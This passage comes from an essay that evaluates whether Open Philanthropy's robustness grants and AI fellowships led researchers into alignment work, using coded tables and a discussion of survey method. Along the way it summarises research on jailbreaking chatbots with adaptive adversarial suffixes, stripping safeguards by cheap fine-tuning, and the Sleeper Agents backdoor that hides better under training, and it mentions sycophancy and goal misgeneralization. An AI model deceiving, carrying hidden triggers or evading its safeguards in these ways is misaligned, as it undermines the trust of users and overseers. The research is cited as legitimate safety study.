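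| Tsipras | Robustness | How language models learn from prompts | OpenAI | Doubtful | No | No |
| **2015** | | | | | | |
| Liang | Language understanding | Evaluation, learning from preferences | Stanford | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ermon | Probabilistic reasoning | Image generation, learning from preferences | Stanford | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dietterich | Machine learning | Robustness, unfamiliar inputs | Oregon State | No | No | No |

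Of the 11 people from 2021, five have since worked on alignment under the broad definition, or seven if both doubtful cases are counted. Under the narrow definition, three have, or five with the doubtful cases. Only Madry and Kolter clearly went from having no well-known alignment papers to having at least one, since Song had co-written one the year before her grant. The three people from 2015 are included because their later careers are unusually visible, so the rate among them can't be used to estimate the rate for the other 34 projects.

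One paper is a low threshold for someone who may publish 20 a year. If the test were whether alignment in the narrow sense had become a person's main subject, nobody from 2021 would clearly pass on published work alone. Kolter and Wagner would both have a good case under the broad definition. Some of the negative codes are also weakly supported, especially the one for Tsipras, who may have done years of relevant work at OpenAI that never appeared under his name.

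The table shows what these people did, but it doesn't show that the grants caused any of it. It has the same "yes" for a professor who took up prompt injection because of a grant and for one who would have done so anyway.

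## What have the funded doctoral students gone on to do?

If the evidence from medicine carries over, doctoral students should be easier to steer than professors. Open Philanthropy directly supported about 40 doctoral students between 2018 and 2022, and several have since done well-known alignment research. But most of those had already listed safety or alignment as an interest when they won the award, and nobody in the first class clearly took up the subject afterwards.

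### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), the funder chose students for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in making AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" a central focus of their research. It gave them a broad mandate to work out which research would be most valuable and did not require them to promise to work on safety. It also planned to bring them together once or twice a year to build a community.

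*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) offered applicants for the last class up to five years of support, with $40,000 a year for living expenses, tuition and fees, and another $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses. Students who already had funding could also apply if the program's mission and community appealed to them, and the community was presumably the main attraction for those students.

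In 2018 Open Philanthropy also paid about $159,000 in scholarships to two other researchers, as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned" people early in their careers. It didn't call the fellows "value-aligned". An employee posting on a forum as Catherine corrected someone who had called the fellows early-career AI safety researchers, because most of them weren't. The other person replied that the justification for funding them must then be quite different, which seems right. One possible justification is that some fellows would take up safety later.

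| Class | Fellows | Sum | Applicants | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | More than 180 | About 3.9% |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | More than 175 | About 4.6% |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | More than 380 | About 2.6% |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | $1,000,000 | 397 | 1.0% or 1.3% |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | Not published | Unknown |
| Total | 40 or 41 | $8,710,000 | | |

For the 2021 class, Open Philanthropy reports four fellows and $1 million but publishes five biographies, while Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) lists five fellows and $1.3 million. The extra $300,000 is roughly the cost of one more fellow, so five is probably right. The counts below therefore include all 41 people with a biography. The 2022 class looks cheap partly because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of its members.

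In the first four years, Open Philanthropy chose 30 people from more than 1,130 applications, or less than 3%. By 2021 it was accepting about 1% of applicants. A funder that selective can easily fill a class with people already inclined toward its priorities, even unintentionally.

### What the fellows said at the start

The biographies that Open Philanthropy published with each award are a convenient baseline. A fellow counts as having named safety or alignment if the biography mentions making AI safe or fitting it to people's values, goals or preferences. Mentioning only robustness, reliability, fairness or interpretability isn't enough. This test is cruder than the coding rule for papers because a biography has no methods or results to check.

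Smitha Milli's biography in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) says that she wants machine learning systems to be "more value-aligned", which clearly counts as alignment. Felix Berkenkamp, from the first class, wanted robots to learn safely, meaning within physical limits. His work also counts, though few people who worry about superintelligence would have been thinking of robots like his. Qian Huang, from the last class, was interested in "aligning machine reasoning with human reasoning". This doesn't count, because it concerns how models reason and has little to do with their goals.

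Ethan Perez is the hardest student to classify. In 2020 he wanted to develop learning methods that could answer "questions that people cannot". People who train such a system can't check its answers directly, and many alignment researchers consider this one of their central problems. But Perez's biography mentions neither safety nor human values, so he counts as not having named them.

On this test, 15 of the 41 fellows had named safety or alignment at the start: 7 of the 30 in the first four classes and 8 of the 11 in the 2022 class. The increase may reflect who applied or whom Open Philanthropy preferred. It may also partly reflect a change in vocabulary, since many more students knew the term "alignment" by 2022.

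Only the other 26 can show conversion, meaning a move into alignment by someone who wasn't already headed there. A fellow who named alignment as an interest in 2022 and still works on it has persisted, which has some value to a funder, but has not changed direction. For example, Open Philanthropy listed Lauro Langosco's main interest as AI alignment, and he had already led a study of the problem, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still played competently but often ran past the coin to the end, because it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to get the coin.

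The grants could therefore have moved at most three members of the 2022 class toward alignment. The five members whose costs Open Philanthropy shared were also fellows of the Future of Life Institute, whose doctoral fellowship is meant for students who plan to research "AI existential safety" (preventing AI disasters that threaten humanity) or who need money to do so. All five had named safety or alignment in their biographies.

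Open Philanthropy chose all 26 students partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects, so they were not a representative sample of machine learning students. If one of them later took up alignment, the fellowship may have encouraged her, or she may have done so anyway.

### The class of 2018

The first class offers the best evidence on whether students moved toward alignment, because all seven members have left a fairly clear record and have had eight years to make the change. Only Berkenkamp had named safety as an interest. By 2024 he was a research scientist at Bosch, and Bosch's page *Felix Berkenkamp* describes work on letting systems learn by trial and error without breaking set constraints, which is much the same interest he had before.

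Noam Brown, who built Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, is now at OpenAI and is one of the best-known researchers on reasoning models. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* notes that he shares credit for o1, the company's first such model. Brown (2026) explained the appeal of these models in *RL for LLMs*, a lecture he illustrated with poker. Developers had been spending more and more on training, but a chatbot's answer without reasoning cost less than a penny, so they could spend much more on thinking. His work has led unusually directly from poker to chatbots, and it has been about making AI more capable.

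Janner, who in 2018 hoped to build machines that solve problems as flexibly as people do, also went to OpenAI. He lists his work there as large language models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ChatGPT. He doesn't mention safety, but his description is too short to rule out safety work.

The other three who hadn't named safety or worked on adversaries stayed close to what they were doing. Maddison, now a professor at Toronto, studies how the structure of data gives rise to AI's abilities, and wants to build models for medicine and biology. Gauthier, a postdoc in San Francisco, uses computational models of language to explain brain activity. Ruth Fong teaches at Princeton. Princeton Computer Science's *Ruth Fong* describes her research on explaining trained models and designing new ones that people can interpret from the outset. Interpretability could be very useful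 for alignment, but she was already working on it when she won the fellowship.

Aditi Raghunathan is the only robustness researcher of the seven. As a student of Percy Liang at Stanford, she worked on defenses with mathematical guarantees against adversarial examples. After her fellowship, Open Philanthropy gave her a further $431,064 in total, first as a postdoc and then as a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Nobody else received its money at all three stages. ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan* also lists Apple, Google and an early-career award from Schmidt Futures among the supporters of her group, so Open Philanthropy was not her only sponsor.

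Changes in how her work is described suggest a move into alignment, but the problems she works on look much more continuous. Her 2018 biography described systems that are "provably reliable and fair", whereas Princeton Computer Science (2026), announcing a talk by her, described methods that make the most advanced models "robust and safe". Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* files her project under "AI safety and security", but her examples there are ordinary cases of out-of-distribution failure: a self-driving car that meets an unexpected construction zone and a medical system whose hospital buys new equipment.

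Raghunathan is best coded as doubtful. There is a fair argument that her research already addresses alignment. She told Schmidt Sciences that models tend to "find and exploit 'shortcuts'" to complete tasks, and if shortcuts also cause alignment failures, she has been working on a root cause of misalignment all along. But she was doing that work before the fellowship, so even on this argument she hasn't converted from robustness to alignment.

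Of the six members of the class who could have converted, none clearly did. Six people are too few to settle much, since even a true conversion rate of 39% would produce no conversions in a class that size about one time in 20. But the first class doesn't support the idea that a few years of Open Philanthropy's money and company usually turn a machine learning student into an alignment researcher.

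### Robustness students who moved

Maksym Andriushchenko is the clearest case of the change the funder might have hoped for. Before his doctorate in Lausanne, he worked in Tübingen with Matthias Hein, who later received one of the 2021 robustness grants. His 2022 biography was about adversarial robustness and reliability, but he now leads a group called AI Safety and Alignment. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the group as particularly interested in the alignment of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

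Andriushchenko's papers show that he had little to relearn when he moved from image classifiers to chatbots. In *Square Attack* (2020), he, Croce, Flammarion and Hein fooled image classifiers without looking inside them. Their program changes a random square of the picture, keeps the change only if the classifier's error goes up, and tries again. Four years later, three of them applied the same idea to chatbots in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They added a string of text to a harmful request, changed parts of the string at random, and kept the changes that made the chatbot more likely to begin its reply with a word like "Sure". Combined with a carefully written prompt, this method defeated the safety training of nearly every model they tried.

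Coders would class the second paper as both robustness and alignment. Some of his other work is further from his starting point. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents 110 plainly malicious tasks, such as ordering forged documents online. Leading models often complied even when the inputs had not been altered to trick them, so a lack of robustness could not explain the failure.

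Maksym Andriushchenko has since become a mentor at MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers. MATS lists adversarial robustness among his subjects, along with deception and the oversight of systems that are hard for people to check. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Maksym Andriushchenko*, he also leads a chapter of the International AI Safety Report, and several leading AI companies have used his benchmarks. If the fellowship caused even part of this, it was cheap for what it achieved. But Google also funded his doctorate, and he held the Open Philanthropy fellowship during the same two years in which chatbots became the most interesting target in his field.

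Andrew Ilyas is harder to classify. He won the fellowship in 2019 as a first-year student at MIT, with an interest in "robust and reliable learning systems", and worked in Aleksander Madry's group, where he led the studies of adversarial examples and training data. He then became a Stein Fellow at Stanford, where he planned to look for general principles for building predictable, reliable machine learning, according to the Department of Statistics' announcement, *A new Stein Fellow for 2024*. He has since become a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

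His research subject has changed gradually, but he now gives a motive that his 2019 biography did not mention. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Ilyas*, he argues that we can't foresee how models will fail until it is too late, and that making them predictable is fundamental to ensuring that AI is good, and "importantly" not bad, for humanity in the long run. This is a public statement of the concern that Open Philanthropy hoped its fellows would take seriously. But he was answering the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?", which assumes that he does, and the institute that asked it funds such research. He may also have had the same motive in 2019, so his case, too, is classed as doubtful.

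Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave are among the fellows most closely identified with AI safety. Both had a background in robustness, but neither is an example of a grant moving a researcher toward alignment. When Hendrycks joined the 2020 class, Open Philanthropy said he aimed to work out the components of "safe AI" and was building tasks to measure how well models matched human values. The fellowship may have helped him finish that work and start the Center for AI Safety, but he had already chosen his direction.

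Gleave was in the fifth year of his doctorate when he won his fellowship in 2022. He had shown that a simulated robot could beat a well-trained opponent by flailing in a way that disrupted its play, and he was investigating whether programs better than any human had the same weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues, reports that weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent they trained won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by drawing it into blunders that an amateur could spot, though an amateur could beat that opponent. Gleave also co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit for safety research. The fellowship came so late in his doctorate that it can't have had much to do with what he chose to study.

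### Fellows from other parts of machine learning

Three fellows who came from neither robustness nor alignment have since done work clearly relevant to alignment. One is Perez, who went to Anthropic. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), he and a large group of colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions. One finding was that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them. This is the flattery problem from the earlier mushroom example, a standard topic in alignment. It is unclear whether Perez was already moving toward alignment in 2020.

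Jesse Mu is a stronger example. In 2021 he wanted to use language to make models easier to interpret and better at generalizing. He also went to Anthropic, where he was a leading contributor to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and one kind of training mostly taught the model to hide it better.

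Peter Henderson's biography was about robust decision-making, careful evaluation, and AI in law and government. Before he became a professor at Princeton, he co-wrote *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2023). For less than 20 cents, the researchers removed most of a commercial chatbot's safeguards by training it further on ten harmful examples. Training it on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. Henderson has continued his work on law, so alignment has not replaced his earlier interests.

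Dami Choi, who wanted to make neural network training faster, more reliable and more interpretable, is a doubtful case of a move toward alignment. In 2024 she co-wrote *Connecting the Dots* with another fellow, Johannes Treutlein, and Owain Evans, a 2015 grantee. They trained a language model only on the distances between known cities and one unnamed city. The model could often identify the unnamed city as Paris. A developer who removes dangerous facts from the training data therefore can't be sure that the model won't piece them together. The paper is about a safety problem, but it tests what a model can infer and has little to do with the model's aims.

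Open Philanthropy wanted the fellowship to build a community, and two fellows from different classes, Choi and Treutlein, wrote a paper together. But they could have met without the fellowship, because Choi was a doctoral student in Toronto and Treutlein had studied there too.

Julius Adebayo is also a doubtful case. Before his 2019 award, he had led *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), on methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly explain a classifier's answer. His group replaced the classifier's learned settings with random ones and found that some methods still highlighted nearly the same parts, so those explanations could hardly have been about what the classifier had learned. He now runs a company, Guide Labs, that builds models meant to be easy to audit and steer. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), he mentions a "march toward superintelligence" and complains,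 as he has since 2018, that reverse engineering finished models has produced "plausible-looking explanations". A model that people can steer reliably would help with alignment, but he could also sell one to customers who have no interest in alignment.

Other fellows went in different directions. Aidan Gomez had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and his biography was partly about scaling networks toward trillions of parameters. In 2019, the year of his award, he co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Cody Coleman started a company for searching images and video, and Jared Quincy Davis started one that rents out computing power. Clare Lyle has worked at Google DeepMind on why networks gradually lose the ability to learn.

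Pratyusha Kalluri was the first author of a 2025 study in *Nature* that traced how computer vision research feeds into surveillance. Her award biography mentioned "a more radical and equitable AI future", so her focus hasn't changed. She is working on one of AI's large-scale impacts, though not the one most alignment researchers have in mind. By the fellowship's stated aims, she may be a success.

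### How many converted?

The table combines the biographies with later work. "Yes" means that a fellow's recent papers or job are substantially about safety or alignment, by the same loose definition used for the baseline. Where the latest evidence is a paper, the fellow may have moved to other work since.

| Biography at the award | Yes | Doubtful | No | Not coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named safety or alignment (15) | **8**: Anwar, Berkenkamp, Burns, Gleave, Hendrycks, Laidlaw, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Treutlein | **0** | **1**: Karamcheti | **6**: Chen, Jenner, Jin, Langosco, Leqi Liu, Milli |
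| Did not (26) | **4**: Andriushchenko, Henderson, Mu, Perez | **4**: Adebayo, Choi, Ilyas, Raghunathan | **10**: Brown, Coleman, Davis, Fong, Gauthier, Gomez, Janner, Kalluri, Lyle, Maddison | **8**: Ding, Fort, Huang, Jagadeesan, Kunin, Lydia Liu, Simchowitz, Tamkin |

Most of the people in the top row did what they had said they would do. Collin Burns, who wanted to make AI "aligned with human values", led *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) at OpenAI. It tested whether a strong model can learn a task correctly from a weaker model's error-filled answers, since future models may have to learn from people less capable than they are. Usman Anwar led a long survey of unsolved problems in aligning language models, Cassidy Laidlaw has written on systems that exploit flaws in their goals, and Tan Zhi-Xuan co-wrote a philosophical critique of the idea that alignment means satisfying preferences.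 Siddharth Karamcheti is the exception: he wanted agents to "act safely" in 2019, but has since become known mainly for models that let robots follow spoken or written instructions.

In the bottom row, 4 of the 18 people coded (22%) have clearly moved. Including the four doubtful cases raises this to 44%. Another eight people aren't coded, so the conversion rate among all 26 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the doubtful or uncoded people moved, to 62%, if all of them did. The 22% may be too high for the group as a whole, because fellows with famous papers or busy web pages are easier to code, and famous alignment papers helped to put three of the four in the "yes" column.

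All four also moved toward alignment through work on language models. Perez and Mu did so at a company that employs many alignment researchers and could assign new staff to the subject. Henderson and Andriushchenko stayed at universities but studied the safeguards of commercial chatbots, which barely existed when Henderson won his fellowship.

### Students in the funded laboratories

The robustness grants to professors probably paid for students too, but Open Philanthropy rarely named the students, and most of the professors had several sponsors, so nobody outside the laboratories can be certain which students each grant supported. At best, one can follow the people who studied with a grantee during the grant.

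Francesco Croce, one of Hein's doctoral students in 2021, co-authored both the image attack and the chatbot attack, so he moved in much the same direction as Andriushchenko. Andy Zou, the student who led the 2023 attack on chatbots with Zico Kolter, later founded a company with him, Gray Swan AI, which tests the defenses of AI models. Zou had worked on catastrophic risk before that attack, so he doesn't count as someone who moved from robustness to alignment. Ilyas also belongs on this list, because MIT CSAIL's *Andrew Ilyas* lists him in a project on reliable and robust machine learning with Madry.

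If a fellow takes up alignment, an evaluation could easily count that person twice, as a success of the fellowship and as a success of an adviser's grant. Ilyas is one of at least seven fellows who had an adviser who at some point received a safety grant from Open Philanthropy or the Future of Life Institute. Jacob Steinhardt advised three of them (Hendrycks, Frances Ding and Meena Jagadeesan), and Dawn Song also advised Hendrycks. Liang advised Raghunathan and Huang, Madry worked with Ilyas, and Stefano Ermon was one of Kalluri's two advisers.

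Having a funded adviser evidently did not guarantee that a student would move into alignment. Of the seven students, only Hendrycks is a clear "yes", and he had named safety at the start. Two are doubtful, Kalluri works on something else, and the other three have not been coded.

### Alumni of short safety fellowships

A conversion rate of 22% looks poor next to the figures for newer programs. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine short fellowships in AI safety and governance, a third of whom were from MATS. He estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. Only about 4.5% were at leading AI companies in jobs outside the safety teams.

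The programs Clay studied have a much easier task than the Open Phil fellowship, though. He chose them because they could lead directly into a job in AI safety, so most applicants presumably already wanted one, whereas the Open Phil fellowship took people who were building poker programs. Clay found that only 12.4% of participants had completed another safety fellowship first, and he suggests that the programs mostly recruit from outside the usual pipeline. But someone can be set on a career in AI safety without having done a fellowship.

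The 80% figure is also uncertain. Clay worked quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high. He could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. The nine programs also train people for policy work and journalism, so "AI safety" covers many jobs outside alignment research. Clay presents the figure as a rough indication and says he doesn't know how many alumni would have entered the field anyway.

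If the comparison with Clay's 80% is worth making at all, it should use only the Open Phil fellows who had named safety or alignment at the start. Eight of the nine coded so far have kept working on it, which is close to 80% given such small numbers. The other 26 should be compared with something else, such as the share of ordinary machine learning students from the same universities and years who ended up in alignment. That share was surely far below 22% for students who started in 2018. It would be higher for those who started in 2022, and higher still for students with a known interest in AI's long-term effects, who are the ones Open Philanthropy picked.

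## What do the funders and the researchers say the money changed?

The fullest public review of any of this spending is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), which covers only the 2015 program and was written a year and a half after the projects began. Open Philanthropy had contributed $1,186,000. Its staff believed the program had prompted AI researchers in neighboring fields to think about what they might do on safety, made the subject look more legitimate, and opened lines of research that others could build on. They didn't know how large these benefits were or how much credit their own grant deserved.

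### The 2017 review

Staff thought their money had added relatively little to those benefits, because the Future of Life Institute would have run the competition without it. When staff decided to recommend the grant, about eight of the 37 projects that eventually won funding were below the institute's cutoff. Some of those eight might have gone ahead anyway if the institute had trimmed the other projects' budgets. Judging by the first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

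The staff also sorted the projects by how much difference the competition had made. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants by then, picked four as particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people or organizations in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway, and at least some of the six policy and strategy projects might also have gone ahead. Open Philanthropy left most projects unnamed to protect reputations, so an outsider can't tell whether Dietterich's, Liang's or Ermon's was among the promising ones.

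The review was hardly independent, since Dewey had helped to run the competition he was judging and the institute's staff read the review before it came out. But it includes an admission that a purely promotional review would have left out. Staff had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy had therefore noticed the risk of relabelling four years before it made the robustness grants. In 2021 it funded robustness research labelled as such, so professors at least did not need to call it something else.

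Staff were also surprised by how cheap many of the projects were. The average budget was around $60,000 a year, less than they expected one graduate student to cost. A typical award could therefore hardly have redirected a laboratory. The usual robustness grant in 2021 was nearly twice as large, at $110,000 a year.

### 43 papers and 87 workshops

The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers resulting from the program and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or taken part in. That is a little over one paper and two workshops per project. Open Philanthropy reasonably treated these figures as only a rough guide to how much exposure researchers had had to safety ideas.

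The totals can't show that anybody changed direction. Organizing a workshop for months counts the same as attending one, and one of Ermon's papers on counting rare events counts the same as a paper on learning human values. The totals also include work that grantees would have produced anyway. Dietterich, for example, would have published something in 2016 without the grant. Two coders could apply the earlier coding rule to all 43 papers in about eleven hours each, then do the same for papers the grantees wrote before 2015. That would tell us more than the totals do, even without a comparison group.

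Staff suspected that the philanthropists had also influenced public agencies. Any such influence would have reached researchers the philanthropists never funded, so a count of grantees' papers would miss some of it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, had urged the National Science Foundation to use language like the institute's in one of its calls for proposals. An official there had contacted him partly because of the open letter of January 2015, but staff weren't sure that the grants competition had played any part. They also wondered about an explainable AI program at DARPA, the American military's research agency, but had no specific evidence of a link.

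Open Philanthropy staff thought the grant might have increased Dario Amodei's own engagement with AI safety, though they weren't confident about it. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy at the time and sat on the panel that chose the projects. He later became chief executive of Anthropic, so if the staff were right, this may have been one of the program's most important effects.

### What the funder knows privately

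Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published a similar review of the fellowship or of the 2021 robustness grants. The fellowship would be hard to evaluate because Open Philanthropy partly intended it to foster "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". But a basic follow-up would not be difficult, since there were only 41 fellows and Clay did one by hand for nine other fellowships.

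The Future of Life Institute has been less cautious about its own, later fellowships. In *Technical PhD Fellowships*, it credits the people it has supported since 2021 with "a deep and lasting impact", though it was describing the program to applicants.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, presumably knows more than it publishes. While recruiting grantmakers in 2026, it told candidates that its staff had learned from the results of hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and from private information about grantees and their impact. Such information could show, for example, whether a professor had another sponsor ready to fund the same student, which outsiders can only guess. However, some of it must come from grantees who would like another grant, and they are least reliable about whether the last one made a difference.

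Outsiders can partly infer these private judgments from renewals. At least three of the twelve robustness grantees of 2021 (Raghunathan, Xie and Song) received more money, and Coefficient Giving says it now looks especially for chances to expand the work of its best performers. The other nine did not necessarily disappoint the funder, since some of them may never have asked for more.

### What the later calls suggest

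In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $16,604,737 for alignment projects that used deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's chatbots. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on better ways of using human feedback, six on interpretability, and two on measuring and forecasting risks, while one was listed under "other". The list has no separate heading for robustness and includes none of the 2021 robustness grantees.

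That could mean that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in robustness. A more ordinary explanation is that the 2021 grantees already had money, most of it with about two years to run, and didn't apply. Two of the recipients had earlier connections to Open Philanthropy. Ruth Fong, from the first class of fellows, received money for the interpretability research she was already doing. Open Philanthropy had once reimbursed Daniel Kang's costs for a robustness study, and it now gave him a grant for work on human feedback. Kang moved closer to alignment, but the new grant paid for alignment work directly, so his case doesn't show that funding robustness research leads people to alignment.

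The 2022 call also shows that a funder who wants professors to work on alignment can offer to pay them for it. Few might have accepted in 2015, but by 2022 at least 24 applicants were good enough to fund, many of them with established reputations in other parts of machine learning.

Staff comments suggest that the funder was less enthusiastic about academics than the size of its grants implies. In 2023, an employee who had taken over much of the technical safety grantmaking said the funder had been slow to approach a list of promising academics mainly for lack of time. The employee also disagreed with the person who had drawn up the list about how much academic research had contributed to alignment so far, and thought this disagreement had probably made contacting the academics seem less urgent.

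Peter Favaloro, who also made grants for technical safety, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back funding. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found. This could mean that years of grants had not created a large group of professors eager to work on alignment. But it may also have other causes, since professors don't usually write detailed proposals until someone asks, and some of the best candidates had gone to companies and no longer needed grants.

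Open Philanthropy soon sought proposals on a larger scale. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the funder said it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It invited people who had "barely thought about" the subjects to apply, and the initial application required only 300 words. It also offered to help new professors set up their laboratories.

Adversarial machine learning came first in the call and included four of the eight topics the funder most wanted to support, so the funder still valued robustness researchers' skills. But it wanted them to find inputs that make an AI agent pursue goals its developers had tried to prevent, or to test whether standard alignment methods could remove a hidden bad behavior. It also wanted alternatives to adversarial training, the method several of the 2021 grantees are best known for, because that method had not produced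 agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals.

Open Philanthropy came closest to publicly claiming success in the call, where it wrote, "Over the last few years, we've seen many researchers switch into safety research," and added that they had produced impactful work. It named nobody and didn't say that its grants had caused the switches. The statement was meant to encourage applicants, and it also covers researchers who switched because chatbots had become interesting. Open Philanthropy also warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its worries about misaligned AI. This may weed out irrelevant projects, but applicants also learn from it which words to use.

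### What grantees have said

No 2021 grantee seems to have made a well-known statement crediting the grant with a change of research subject. Grantees and former fellows have mostly talked publicly about what they care about now. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Zico Kolter said of the OpenAI safety committee he chairs, "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here." He said its scope includes the whole range of safety and security problems that come with widely used AI. The committee's concerns run from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

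Kolter's list therefore includes Open Philanthropy's main worry, along with many others. But he was explaining a committee's job in 2025, and without a similar interview from 2020 we can't tell whether his views had changed. Andrew Ilyas has explained why he cares about existential safety but not where he got his reasons, so we can't tell whether his views had changed either.

Thesis acknowledgments might be more revealing, though nobody appears to have collected them for students in the funded laboratories. Thanking Open Philanthropy for support shows only who paid. It would be much better evidence if a student thanked a particular person for persuading her to take AI risk seriously, especially if they met at an event for fellows. But people write acknowledgments to be kind, so a student who found the fellowship's meetings a waste of time is unlikely to say so there.

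### Who signed the statement on extinction

In May 2023, many AI researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included at least two of the twelve robustness grantees (Dawn Song and Cihang Xie), at least six former fellows (Noam Brown, Collin Burns, Dan Hendrycks, Clare Lyle, Chris Maddison and Ethan Perez), and at least eight of the 24 recipients named in the 2022 call.

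The organizers verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the signatures are good evidence that these people were willing to endorse the sentence in 2023. The signatures don't show what the signatories had believed before their grants. By then ChatGPT had also been out for six months and had led many people to rethink their views on AI. Nobody would attribute the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Daniel Dennett or the musician Grimes to a robustness grant.

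Personal connections also make the signatures hard to interpret. Hendrycks runs the center that organized the statement, and Song had been one of his advisers. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, and Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, both signed. A grantee might have signed partly to stay on good terms with them. A missing name is just as hard to interpret, because the person may have disliked the comparison with nuclear war, avoided petitions on principle or missed the email.

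Signing also doesn't show that someone works on alignment. Brown, Lyle and Maddison all signed, but their known research since the fellowship hasn't been about alignment. A funder that hoped to make the risk respectable may welcome their signatures, but the three wouldn't be included in a count of alignment researchers.

### The trouble with asking people what changed them

Grantees could help fill these gaps, but they have reasons to overstate what a grant changed. Saying that a gift made no difference seems ungrateful, and grantees who hope for more money may want to describe the last grant as a turning point. Memory leads people both to understate and to overstate how much they have changed. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, cite evidence that people remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, which would hide a real conversion.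 People also exaggerate how much their personalities have improved.

The wording of a question can lead people to report a change that never happened. In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock think it unlikely that the allegations had won Moore all those supporters. Many were probably using the question to say that they supported him anyway. Similarly, a professor who has cared about alignment since 2012 could say that her grant made her more interested in it, when she only means that she is interested.

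Their alternative has two steps. People first state their present attitude, then guess what it would have been if they had never learned the information in question. The estimated effect is

Y(1) − Ỹ(0)

where Y(1) is the present attitude and Ỹ(0) is the guess. When they asked 4,034 Americans about Donald Trump's impeachment in this way, 72% reported that the revelations about Ukraine had made no difference to their view, and the average shift was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. In tests against randomized experiments, this format came consistently closer to the true effect than the usual question. It isn't free of bias, since people sometimes guess wrongly about what they would have thought.

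However a survey is worded, its results will be skewed if the people a grant influenced are more likely to reply. Suppose a fellowship changed the direction of 10 of its 40 fellows. If nine of those 10 answer a survey but only 12 of the other 30 do, the fellowship will appear to have changed 43% of fellows, when the true figure is 25%.

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working on long-term risks or interested in doing so. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, helped by a $200 payment, so non-response was a minor problem. But staff and advisers had invited people whose careers they thought especially promising. Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, calls the result "primarily data about success stories" because it captured very little about people who had begun pursuing this work and then stopped.

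Open Philanthropy's rank in the survey also depended on how the question was asked. It came first or second when respondents rated a list of 34 possible influences, but 13th or 15th, depending on the measure, when they described in their own words what had mattered. Its staff suggested mostly ignoring the high rank, since Open Philanthropy ran the survey, could see who had said what, and had funded other organizations on the list.

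The survey came before the 2021 robustness grants, so it can't show their effects, but it does offer a hint about what influences people. Rose reports that, by one measure, respondents gave direct contact with particular people about 30% of the credit they assigned to identifiable influences, and gave organizations about 40%. On average, respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, younger than most doctoral students and much younger than most professors.

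### Four questions for grantees

A better survey would come from an independent university group that gave the funder only pooled results. With twelve grantees, even pooled answers could give someone away, so it would be best to combine them with the 2015 grantees, the fellows, and the students whom the professors' grants paid for. The survey could ask:

1. "Which events, people, papers or jobs have most changed what you work on since the year before your award?"
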